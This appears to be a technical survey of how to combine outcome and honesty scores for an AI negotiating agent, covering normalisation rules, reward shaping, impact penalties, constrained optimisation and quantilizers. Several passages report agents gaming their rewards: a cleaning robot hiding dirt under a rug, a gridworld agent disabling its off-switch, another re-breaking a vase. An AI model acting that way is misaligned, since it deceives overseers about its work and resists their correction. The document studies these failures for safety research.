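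The idea's origin is unclear. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, the economist Kenneth Arrow credited it in 1951 to Abraham Kaplan, apparently from conversation. Arrow had proved that no rule for combining people's rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. This condition is called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it differs from Nash's second condition, which has the same name.

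In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) argued that this condition must be dropped if strength of preference is to count. Evidence that Ann prefers tea to coffee more strongly than Bob prefers coffee to tea must come from how each of them compares the two drinks with other things. Dhillon and Mertens weakened Arrow's conditions, mainly by letting the group's ranking respond to intensity, and proved that only one rule satisfies the weakened conditions. That rule normalises each person's utilities to a 0 to 1 scale and adds them up.

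Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, reached the same rule from simpler axioms. They assume that the group prefers any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, and then restrict the rate at which it trades one person's utility for another's:

- The rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences.
- The rate stays the same if people change their minds only about redundant options, meaning options that everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the others.
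- The rule treats everyone alike.

Their proof needs at least three people. With only two, the first axiom imposes no constraint, because there is no third person whose preferences could affect the rate. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an objective with one outcome term and one process term.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, gave a proof that works for two people. They start from Harsanyi's weighted sum and measure strength of preference by differences on the 0-to-1 scale. Under their extra axiom, the group must be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. For the negotiator, bluffing scores 1 higher than full candour on terms and 1 lower on honesty, so the two options must tie, which is possible only if the weights are equal.

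The axiom therefore assumes that going from the worst terms to the best matters exactly as much as going from the least honest option to the most honest. When the axiom is applied to people, Karni and Weymark defend this equal weighting as an ethical judgement, following the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction rests on ethical principle, not science. They don't claim to have a compelling argument for using the rule in practice.

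### An option nobody would choose

Suppose the negotiator could also make a clumsy bluff (D) that offends the other side and leaves the client far worse off, with an outcome score of −8 and an honesty score of 2. The ordinary bluff has the same honesty score and gets much better terms, so the agent would never choose D. But D extends the range of the outcome scores from 8 points to 20.

| Option | Total without D | Total with D |
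|---|---|---|
| A: bluff | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: disclose selectively | 1.04 | 1.42 |
| C: full candour | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| D: clumsy bluff | – | 0.00 |

The agent now chooses full candour. Range normalisation is equivalent to weighting honesty by the range of the outcome scores divided by the range of the honesty scores. Without D this weight is 8/6, or 1.33, which is inside the band from 1.25 to 1.5 where selective disclosure ranks first. D's disastrous outcome widens the range of outcome scores and raises the weight to 20/6, or 3.33, so the difference between good and middling terms counts for less relative to honesty.

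Adding a very dishonest option has the opposite effect. If the agent could also forge a document, scoring 10 on outcome and −4 on honesty, the weight on honesty would fall to 8/12 and the agent would bluff. Anyone who controls the menu could steer the agent by adding options it will reject. Karni and Weymark acknowledge the same flaw in the version for groups of people, where a new option that one person likes best can reverse the group's ranking of two others.

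The rule also ignores the size of the differences between options. If the three honesty scores were 6, 6.1 and 6.2, that 0.2-point gap would count as much as the 8-point gap in terms. And when there are only two options and each is better on one objective, each option gets a 1 and a 0, so the agent is always indifferent. If we break such ties by giving honesty a weight of 1.02, the agent chooses B from the full menu of A, B and C, but C when only B and C are available. This violates contraction consistency, the condition that Sen's polite guest also violated.

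### Moral theories with different units

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true has a similar problem. One proposal is to maximise expected choice-worthiness. Under each theory, every option gets a score for how strong the reasons for choosing it are. The person then averages each option's scores across the theories, weighted by how much she believes each theory. But each theory's scores have their own unit.

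Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, illustrate this with two forms of utilitarianism, based on total and average wellbeing. If we make their scores agree for worlds with one person, the total view determines almost every real choice about population size, even for someone who thinks the average view is much more likely. The average view determines almost all of these choices if the scores agree at 10¹⁰⁰ people instead.

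The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed applying range normalisation to the theories within each decision. Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli have both objected that range normalisation is arbitrary, because other rules look just as fair. Sen's alternative amounts to equalising the distance from the mean score to the minimum, and Sepielli's equalises the distance from the maximum to the mean. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues added three more rules, which equalise the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), the average distance from the median, or the average difference between two options.

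We can apply all six to the negotiator, counting each option equally. The table lists the weights on honesty, in the units of the original scores.

| What the rule equalises | Weight, A to C | Choice | Weight with D | Choice with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.33 | B | 3.33 | C |
| Mean minus minimum | 1.10 | A | 4.70 | C |
| Maximum minus mean | 1.63 | C | 2.36 | C |
| Variance | 1.32 | B | 2.83 | C |
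| Average distance from median | 1.33 | B | 2.30 | C |
| Average difference between options | 1.33 | B | 2.86 | C |

Sen and Sepielli were right that the choice of rule matters, since one of their two suggestions leads to bluffing and the other to full candour. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both because each suggestion treats a theory and its mirror image differently. If we reverse a theory's scores, so that its best option becomes its worst, the distance from the mean to the minimum becomes the distance from the maximum to the mean, and the reversed theory would get a different unit.

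Their objection to range normalisation is about theories that sort options into just two groups. Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range over all possible options, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as going from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in the ban were 0.000001%.

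### Two arguments for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want a rule that gives theories "equal say", meaning that theories a person finds equally credible have equal influence on that person's decisions. They make this precise in two ways.

In the geometric version, a theory's scores are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per option. The negotiator's outcome scores are the point (12, 7, 4), and the honesty scores are the point (2, 6, 8). A theory that scored every option the same would have no influence, and the points for all such theories lie on one straight line. The further a point is from this line, the more influence its theory has. The outcome scores are about 5.7 away from the line, and the honesty scores are about 4.3 away. Dividing each set of scores by its distance gives them equal influence. This is the same as equalising their variances, because the distance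 is proportional to the standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

The result depends on how we measure distance. Adding up the differences along each axis gives the rule based on distance from the median, while taking only the largest difference gives range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer ordinary straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that it isn't obviously the right choice.

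The other argument is based on voting power. Suppose we don't know how the person's confidence is divided among theories, and we add a tiny amount of confidence in one of them. The chance that this changes the choice between two options is proportional to the gap between them on that theory. Equalising this chance across theories leads to the rule about average differences. But changing the choice also makes a bigger difference, according to the theory, when the gap is large. Multiplying the chance by the gap gives a quantity proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap between two options is twice the variance. Variance normalisation is the only rule that both arguments can support, so the paper tentatively concludes that it is the best.

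### Which options count?

Like the other rules, variance normalisation gives the negotiator a different weight once D is available. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any rule of this type can lead to cycles if we apply it separately to each decision. Their example has three theories with different rankings:

| Theory | Confidence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| R | 40% | C, B, A |
| S | 30% | A, C, B |
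| T | 30% | B, A, C |

With two options, every such rule adds up the confidence on each side. B beats A by 70% to 30%, C beats B by 70% to 30%, and A beats C by 60% to 40%. An objective with three separately normalised terms could produce the same kind of cycle.

They therefore recommend normalising once, across all the decisions the person might face. Adding an option to one menu then doesn't change the units, and some decisions can have higher stakes than others. But this requires a measure over options, which sets how much each option counts towards the variance. They base this measure on the person's prior probabilities, before any evidence, of facing each set of options. If they used her current probabilities, the units would change as she learned more, and she might make choices she could foresee regretting.

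A small change in the measure can change the choice. If A, B and C count equally, the negotiator switches from selective disclosure to full candour once D has more than about 1.4% of the total. Few designers could defend a probability of 1% over one of 2% for an option that no sensible agent would take. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that their rule is hard to apply, because they intend it as a standard of correct choice, not as a practical procedure.

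### The problem on the forums

Writers on LessWrong encountered the same problem when considering animals and artificial agents. Suppose you think it equally likely that a human matters as much as one chicken or as much as a million chickens. If you set the human's value at 1 in both cases, the chicken's average value is about 0.5, so a human is worth about two chickens. If you set the chicken's value at 1 instead, the human's average value is about 500,000. Brian Tomasik discussed this as a two-envelopes problem. Stuart Armstrong, who worked with others on a general theory of such comparisons, found no satisfying answer.

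Abram Demski, in *comparing utilities*, was more concerned with whether people gain by exaggerating. Suppose one team scores the negotiator's terms and another scores its honesty, and the first team claims that middling terms are as bad as poor ones. The outcome scores become 12, 4 and 4 for bluffing, selective disclosure and full candour. Under range normalisation the totals are 1, 0.67 and 1, so bluffing ties with full candour and selective disclosure loses. If a coin breaks the tie, exaggerating has helped the first team, which can now expect terms worth 8 instead of 7. Under variance normalisation the false scores have a larger variance, so the rule shrinks them more, and the negotiator chooses full candour, which gives the team the worst terms.

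Demski notes that variance normalisation removes the incentive to exaggerate only if everyone agrees on how likely the outcomes are. The voting theorist Jameson Quinn warned him strongly against the rule, partly because of this assumption. Demski came to think that range normalisation might work better in practice, even though people can exploit it. These problems would matter if competing teams supplied the scores, but not if a single honest designer supplied both.

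### Garrabrant's geometric expectation

In a series of LessWrong posts in 2022, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant explored a different kind of average. The geometric expectation of a lottery multiplies the utilities of its prizes, each raised to the power of its probability:

G(L) = u(O₁)^p₁ × u(O₂)^p₂ × … × u(Oₙ)^pₙ

Doubling every utility doubles G for every lottery, since the probabilities add up to 1, so the unit doesn't affect the ranking, but the choice of zero can. An even chance of 20 or 4 is worth about 8.9, as it was with expected logarithms, so it ranks below a certain 10. If we add 10 to every utility, the lottery is worth √420, or about 20.5, and ranks above the certain option, which is now worth 20.

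The geometric average suits quantities that have a real zero and grow by multiplication, such as a gambler's money. Suppose each toss of a coin multiplies her money by 1.5 or by 0.6. The geometric average is about 0.95, so her money tends to shrink over repeated tosses, even though the ordinary average is 1.05. After 100 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, she has about half a percent of what she started with. But if many gamblers each toss once and pool their winnings, the ordinary average is the better guide.

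We can also take a geometric average across the parts of an objective. Giving the scores for terms and honesty an exponent of 1/2 each ranks options as the plain product does, so the choice depends on the zero points in the same way. If we subtract 6 from the outcome scores, full candour has a negative outcome score, so its geometric average is undefined.

In his case against the independence axiom, Garrabrant takes each person's expected utility and then the geometric average across people. This ranks options the same way as Nash's product if the zero is at the disagreement point. Suppose a couple want to live in different cities, and each has a utility of 9 in their preferred city and 1 in the other. Either city gives a geometric average of √(9 × 1), or 3. A coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so the geometric average is also 5. Independence doesn't allow the toss to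 be better than both cities, and Diamond objected to it for the same reason.

Garrabrant concludes that the independence axiom is wrong. It requires the couple to judge the outcome on heads without regard to what would have happened on tails. But if they choose a policy before the toss, the two outcomes can be parts of one fair bargain, in which the person who loses had an equal chance of winning.

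One reply is that the bargain isn't stable. Once the coin has landed, moving to the winning city has a value of 3 again and another toss has a value of 5, so the couple should keep tossing. Garrabrant can answer that they should stick to the policy they chose, but then they would be acting because of the policy and not because of the options they now have. Another reply makes fairness part of the outcome, as Sen did with the act of choosing. "Living in Boston after a fair toss" would then be a better outcome than "living in Boston because one of us insisted", and the couple could satisfy independence and still toss the coin.

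The zero raises further objections. If we take the geometric expectation over the prizes of a lottery, any chance of a prize with zero utility makes the whole lottery worth zero. This violates continuity and, as with infinite penalties, makes small and large risks of that prize equally bad. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson criticised theories in which what one should do depends on facts the decision can't affect. Under a geometric average of total welfare, saving ten lives counts for more if there are fewer people elsewhere, so someone might have to study distant galaxies before deciding what to do on Earth.

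### Equal say for terms and honesty

Fairness is a good reason for giving people equal influence, but, as with Diamond's coin toss, it has little force for one agent with two scores. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the same objection for moral theories, that one can't be unfair to a theory, and they disagree among themselves about whether equal say shows how theories really compare. One can still argue that a person who doesn't know which theory is true shouldn't let their decision depend on an arbitrary unit. But the negotiator's designer may be certain that the terms and honesty both matter, and unsure only about how much. Normalising the scores doesn't resolve that uncertainty, because it is about the trade-off weight itself.

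The closest case in their paper is a footnote on goods that may have no common measure, such as a development programme's benefits to people and its harm to the environment. They speculate that normalising the two values could let a government decide while giving each equal consideration. An outcome term and a process term fit this description fairly well. But the designer would still have to accept the implications of equal consideration, which are odd under variance normalisation.

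Suppose an honesty score has one value for lying and another for not lying. If one in a hundred of the options in the measure is a lie, the gap between the two values is about 10 standard deviations. If half of them are lies, the gap is only 2. With the same outcome scores, an agent that often had the chance to lie would therefore lie for a fifth of the gain that an agent with few such chances would require. Range normalisation avoids this result because it does not depend on how common the options are, but the single worst option then sets the scale.

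A designer could instead normalise both scores over a fixed list of reference cases. The resulting choices would stay the same under any change of zero or unit in either score, and new menus wouldn't affect them. But choosing the cases sets the trade-off weight, so the designer should check whether that weight is acceptable. For the negotiator, that means asking whether it is reasonable to give up 1.33 points of terms for one point of honesty, the kind of question Keeney asked people directly.

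## 1999 to 2022: rewards, penalties and constraints for agents that act over time

So far the negotiator has made a single choice between tactics. A real negotiation takes many steps, and each offer affects what the negotiator can do next. Researchers study problems of this kind in reinforcement learning, where artificial agents learn by trial and error. They also combine scores for what an agent achieves with scores for how it acts.

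### Adding a constant to every step

At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the expected value of

R₁ + γ·R₂ + γ²·R₃ + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a γ of 0.9 means that a reward counts for 10% less with every step of delay. The best policy has the highest expected return.

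Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best policy stays the same. Adding a constant b to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged if the task never ends and the discount factor γ is below 1, because it adds b + γ·b + γ²·b + …, or b/(1 − γ), to the return of every policy. With a γ of 0.9, one extra point per step adds 10 points to each return.

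Adding a constant to the reward at every step matters if the agent can influence when the task ends. Suppose one route earns a total reward of 5 in 3 steps and another earns 6 in 5 steps, with no discounting. The longer route is better. If we subtract 1 per step, the returns become 2 and 1, so the shorter route is better. If we add 1 per step, they become 8 and 11, so the longer route is better. Subtracting 0.5 per step makes the two routes tie.

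A constant per step is therefore a process term based on how long the agent takes, and its effect depends on the unit of the other rewards. If the two routes earned 2.5 and 3, they would tie at a penalty of 0.25 per step. If an agent in a maze receives only a reward of −1 per step, it heads for the exit because that is the only way to stop losing points. Adding 1 to each reward makes it indifferent between all routes. Adding 2 gives it +1 per step, so it has a reason never to leave.

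### Extra rewards that cancel out

An agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal may take a very long time to find it. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried this in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

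Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out how to add such rewards without changing the best policy. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, uses a simplified bicycle example with four positions in a row before the goal. Each move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each move forward also earns a bonus of 3, the agent gains 2 by moving forward and loses 1 by moving back, so it can accumulate reward forever by going back and forth. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions give the same bonus for moving forward but subtract 3 for moving back. The agent then loses 2 in total by going forward and back, as it did without the bonus.

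The general proof works the same way. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

to its return. The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens between each bracket and the next. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the first part shrinks towards zero as long as the potentials are bounded. The extra rewards then change the return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the task does end, the potential should be zero in every final state, because otherwise the extra rewards could influence where or when the agent finishes.

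Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some tasks unless we assume more about the task. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, their proof relied on an assumption about which states can lead to which, and Jenner and colleagues proved a similar result under weaker assumptions in 2022. In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the original theorem to potentials that change over time.

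Potentials can still make learning faster. In one of the original experiments, an agent crossed a grid where a fifth of its moves went in a random direction. Each position's potential was minus the estimated number of steps left to the goal, so the potential rose as the agent got closer. The agent learned substantially faster with these potentials. Wiewiora explained the effect in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) by proving that a learner without the extra rewards makes exactly the same updates if it uses the potentials as its first guess about how good each state is.

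A process term of this form therefore doesn't change which policy is best. Suppose the negotiator's tactics lead to states whose potentials are the honesty scores 2, 6 and 8, and the potential is zero before and after the talks. With no discounting, the agent gains 2, 6 or 8 when it picks a tactic and loses the same amount when the talks end. The totals are 12, 7 and 4, so it bluffs. Doubling the honesty scale or moving its zero can't change this choice, because the honesty scores have no effect on it.

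Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) extended these results in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by describing every change to a reward function that preserves the best policies. They studied reward functions learned from data, such as expert demonstrations. Several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data, so a learned outcome term can be arbitrary in more than its zero and unit.

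A change to one reward that preserves its best policy can still change the best policy under a combined objective. If the negotiator's outcome scores changed from 12, 7 and 4 to 12, 11 and 4, bluffing would still be best on outcome alone. But the sums with honesty would be 14, 17 and 12, so the agent would disclose selectively instead of bluffing. Adding potentials is safer. It shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking by a sum. It can still change their ranking by a product of two returns, because it moves the zero point of one factor.

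### Charging the agent for side effects

A reward function that mentions only one aspect of the world gives the agent no reason to care about the rest. A factory robot might break expensive equipment to finish a task slightly sooner. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for the agent's impact on its surroundings:

reward − λ × impact

This is an additive combination with a negative process term and a trade-off weight λ, measured in points of reward per point of impact. If the reward is in pounds and impact is the number of vases the robot breaks, λ is a price in pounds per vase. Anyone who converts the reward to pence must also multiply λ by 100.

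Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure of impact that doesn't require a list of things to leave alone. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its main one. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could expect on that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

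penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Breaking the equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so it incurs a large penalty even if none of the goals mentions equipment. The penalty also counts increases in what the agent could achieve. If it counted only losses, the agent could resist being switched off without penalty, because staying on makes every goal easier.

The size of the penalty depends on the units of the auxiliary goals, which are arbitrary. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by a scale. The agent maximises the return from

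R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the main reward. One option for the scale is the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing, Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), provided that all the auxiliary rewards are positive.

Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 6 and 4 to the agent if it does nothing, and 3 and 5 if it breaks the equipment. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 6 + 4 = 10, so the ratio is 0.4. Multiplying both goals' rewards by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, at 400/1,000. But the ratio depends on where zero is set. Adding 5 to all four values leaves the penalty at 4 and doubles the scale to 20, so the ratio falls to 0.2.

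The other option is to divide by the penalty for some mild action. The constants then cancel in both the numerator and the denominator, and Turner and colleagues prove that the agent's reward stays the same if all the auxiliary rewards undergo the same positive affine transformation. Neither divisor corrects for rescaling only one auxiliary goal. If only the first goal's rewards were ten times larger, the first ratio would be 31/64, or about 0.48, because that goal would count for more than the other.

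### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grids. In four of them the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal, and in the fifth it earned 1 for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Each grid had a possible side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out
- bumping into a person
- disabling an off-switch
- putting the vase back on the belt after rescuing it
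- stopping a pallet that was already on its way to someone

The auxiliary goals were 30 reward functions that gave each state a random value between 0 and 1, and λ was 0.67. The table shows which tests each agent failed. An agent passes a test if it gets the best available outcome. Relative reachability is an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

| Agent | Passed | Failed |
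|---|---|---|
| Full method, planning nine steps ahead | 5 of 5 | None |
| Same penalty, learned without a model of the grid | 4 of 5 | Off-switch |
| Compared with never having acted | 4 of 5 | Vase |
| Penalised only for losses | 4 of 5 | Off-switch |
| Compared with the starting state | 3 of 5 | Off-switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability | 3 of 5 | Off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | 2 of 5 | Crate, person, off-switch |

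Random goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough in the crate test. This supports the idea that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve many others. But the environments were tiny, and the best agent had a perfect model of each one.

The variants in the middle of the table differ partly in what counts as zero impact. In the vase test, an agent that compares the world with one where it never acted is penalized for as long as the vase it rescued stays intact. It therefore collects the reward for saving the vase and then puts it back on the belt to break. The full method avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Choosing what counts as zero impact is therefore part of specifying what the designer wants from the agent, much like choosing the minimum standard of honesty that could serve as a disagreement point in Nash's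 rule.

The unit of the main reward still matters. Reaching the goal was worth 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of the auxiliary goals. The penalty then equalled the scale, so their ratio was 1 and the agent's reward for reaching the goal was 1 − λ. This reward was 0.33 when λ was 0.67, and the agent never finished the task when λ was above 1. If the goal had been worth 0.5, the reward for reaching it with a λ of 0.67 would have been −0.17. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying the main reward by c requires multiplying λ by c to keep the same policy.

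They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This partly avoids the problem of units, because a designer who had halved the rewards would stop at half the λ. The designer must be able to watch the agent at each setting and recognise when it has become useful, which is easier in a grid than in a negotiation.

### A floor instead of a price

A designer who doesn't know how much a point of honesty is worth may still know how much honesty is enough. In constrained optimisation, the agent gets the best outcome it can while staying within a limit on the process term:

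maximise E[outcome] subject to E[process cost] ≤ d

Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes set out the theory for agents that act over time. For the negotiator, a limit on dishonesty is the same as a floor on its honesty score. A floor of 5 rules out bluffing, which scores 2, but allows selective disclosure, which scores 6, and full candour, which scores 8. The negotiator chooses selective disclosure because its outcome scores 7, compared with 4 for full candour.

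Halving the outcome scores, adding 10 to them or subtracting 6 from them doesn't change the choice, because none of these affects which options meet the floor or which of those has the best outcome. The floor is on the honesty scale, so it has to change with that scale. If someone doubles the honesty scores, the floor has to rise from 5 to 10.

However, the formula limits the expected cost, so the agent can make up for dishonesty with honesty elsewhere. A lottery with a 25% chance of bluffing and a 75% chance of selective disclosure has an expected honesty score of exactly 5 and an expected outcome score of 8.25, which beats the 7 for selective disclosure. An agent that only had to meet the floor on average would bluff a quarter of the time. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) raises the same issue about physical safety. Many methods limit the expected sum of costs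 over an episode, and they can't guarantee that every state is safe because a low cost at one step can compensate for a high cost at another. Applying the floor to each tactic separately prevents this kind of compensation. It also requires only ordinal honesty scores, whereas averaging them requires an interval scale.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the constraint into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises

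u + μ·(v − 5)

where u is the outcome score, v the honesty score and μ the multiplier. The solver adjusts μ until the best policy just meets the floor. For the negotiator, μ is 1.25, the weight at which bluffing and selective disclosure tie. It is also the cost of a slightly higher floor, since raising the floor from 5 to 5.1 would lower the best expected outcome by 0.125.

Replacing u with a·u + b, where a is positive, changes the multiplier from μ to a·μ, the same adjustment any weighted sum needs to keep the policy unchanged. Halving the outcome scores halves μ to 0.625, and the lottery is still 25% bluffing and 75% selective disclosure. The multiplier is a trade-off weight, but the solver computes it from the floor and the scores, so it adjusts automatically when the units change.

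Fixing the multiplier in advance removes this invariance. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) does this with a cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and it earned a reward for every cell that didn't look dirty to its sensor. Trained on this reward alone, it covered two of the four patches of dirt and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 for covering dirt and for still carrying dirt at the end. The robot trained with these penalties covered nothing and delivered two patches.

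The penalty of 2 was large enough because the sensor gave a reward of only 1 for each clean-looking cell. If the reward had been 3, hiding dirt would still have earned a net 1. The evidence for the penalty is also limited. Osei used a single layout, and the second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned partly from demonstrations of cleaning without hiding dirt. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot drifted back towards its old performance.

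A more general result in the paper is an identity that holds in every episode:

sensor reward = patches delivered + penalised acts

Each patch that stops looking dirty has reached the bin, gone under a rug or stayed in the robot's grip. If a hard limit allows at most K penalised acts, the robot delivers at least as many patches to the bin as the total sensor reward minus K. Osei proved this but didn't train a robot with a hard limit. The bound works because all three quantities are counts of dirt and so share a unit and a zero, unlike the client's terms and the negotiator's honesty.

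A floor also has drawbacks. The negotiator gets no more credit for an honesty score of 8 than for a 6, and it must refuse a tactic that scores 4.9 however good the terms would be. Philosophers have debated absolute prohibitions that work the same way. If no available tactic meets the floor, the rule does not select one.

### Choosing from what people ordinarily do

Some rules for good conduct are hard to put into a score of any kind. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that uses examples of ordinary behaviour instead. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her article, which appeared in 2016. She called the agent a quantilizer, and it works in three steps:

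1. Take a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action, for instance how likely a person would be to take it.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Pick at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, keeping the actions' relative probabilities.

With a q of 0.1, the agent samples from the best 10% of what people do. With a q of 1, it imitates them, and as q approaches zero, it picks the best action that anyone might take.

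Suppose 5% of human negotiators would bluff, 55% would disclose selectively and 40% would be fully candid. The top 20% by outcome consists of the 5% who would bluff and another 15% who would disclose selectively.

| Option | Outcome score | People | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bluff | 12 | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| B: disclose selectively | 7 | 55% | 75% | 0% |
| C: full candour | 4 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

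The quantilizer uses only the order of the actions' expected utilities. Changing the zero or unit of the outcome scores therefore has no effect. Replacing expected utilities of 12, 7 and 4 with 144, 49 and 16, or with any other numbers in the same order, also has no effect. Such replacements must come after averaging, because squaring the utilities of the individual prizes first could change which of two actions has the higher expected utility.

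The formula no longer has a process term. The base distribution replaces it, on the assumption that people rarely do what they consider unacceptable. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, describes this assumption in terms of a teacher, who may forget to mention some mistakes but shouldn't leave out those they often make themselves.

Taylor's main result limits how much harm this can do. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Let P(a) be an action's base probability and c(a) any cost that is never negative and that nobody included in the utility function. Then

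expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ Σₐ (P(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

So a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of imitating people, and one that samples from the top 1% at most 100 times. In the negotiator's case, the probability of bluffing rises from 5% to 25%. If only bluffing has a hidden cost, the expected cost becomes five times as large, which is exactly the limit. Among all agents that respect this limit for every possible cost function, the quantilizer gets the highest expected utility, because it puts as much probability on the best actions as the limit allows.

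A quantilizer is also less affected than range normalisation by an option nobody would choose. The clumsy bluff that pushed the negotiator to full candour would affect a quantilizer only to the extent that people actually used that bluff.

### When the guarantee applies

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides what the designer wants into an explicit reward and an implicit reward that the designer left out. The quantilizer gives the best guarantee if the implicit reward has an upper limit, so that actions may be much worse than they look but not much better. If it has only a lower limit, plain maximising or imitation gives a better guarantee. With neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

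Carey showed that a weighted sum of reward and imitation does not work as well, because its losses can be unlimited. An agent that maximises such a sum usually takes the same action every time. Suppose the negotiator maximises its outcome score plus 1.5 times the logarithm of the action's base probability. Bluffing scores about 7.5 and selective disclosure about 6.1, so it always bluffs, which is 20 times as often as people do. If we halve the outcome scores, the totals fall to about 1.5 for bluffing and 2.6 for selective disclosure, so it never bluffs. The agent's choice therefore depends once again on the units of the outcome score. Language model training uses a similar sum, with a penalty for departing from a reference model.

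Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop and playing video pinball. Each had a flawed reward, such as points for leaning forward in the hopping task. In all three, quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents that maximised the flawed reward. Compared with imitation, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The agents learned from limited samples of human play, so they only approximated true quantilizers.

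The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices. If an agent with a q of 0.1 chooses each of ten statements separately, each statement can be up to 10 times as likely as in the base distribution, so a particular sequence of ten can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. The total expected harm is still at most 10 times that of imitation if each statement causes harm separately, but it can be far greater if the harm comes from the combination, as with a fraud that requires ten misleading statements in a row. Applying the quantilizer once to whole negotiations restores the factor of 10, but the agent then has to rank complete plans.

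*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises more basic objections. It is unclear where a trusted base distribution should come from or how to choose q, since lowering q may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers. For the negotiator, q and the base distribution together determine how much dishonesty the agent accepts for better terms, though neither has a unit that someone could rescale. If 20% of people bluffed instead of 5%, a quantilizer with a q of 0.2 would bluff every time.

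### Quantilizers and language models

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists quantilizers among the ways to limit how hard an AI system optimises, alongside satisficers, which take the first action above some threshold. It presents such designs as a safeguard in case bad behaviour goes undetected during training.

Best-of-N sampling is similar to the quantilizer and is now easy to build with language models. A model generates N responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and the procedure returns the highest-scoring one. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, and no response becomes more than N times as likely as it was in a single sample, because it must first appear among the N samples. With five samples from the human negotiators' distribution, the chance of a bluff is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, close to the quantilizer's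 25%.

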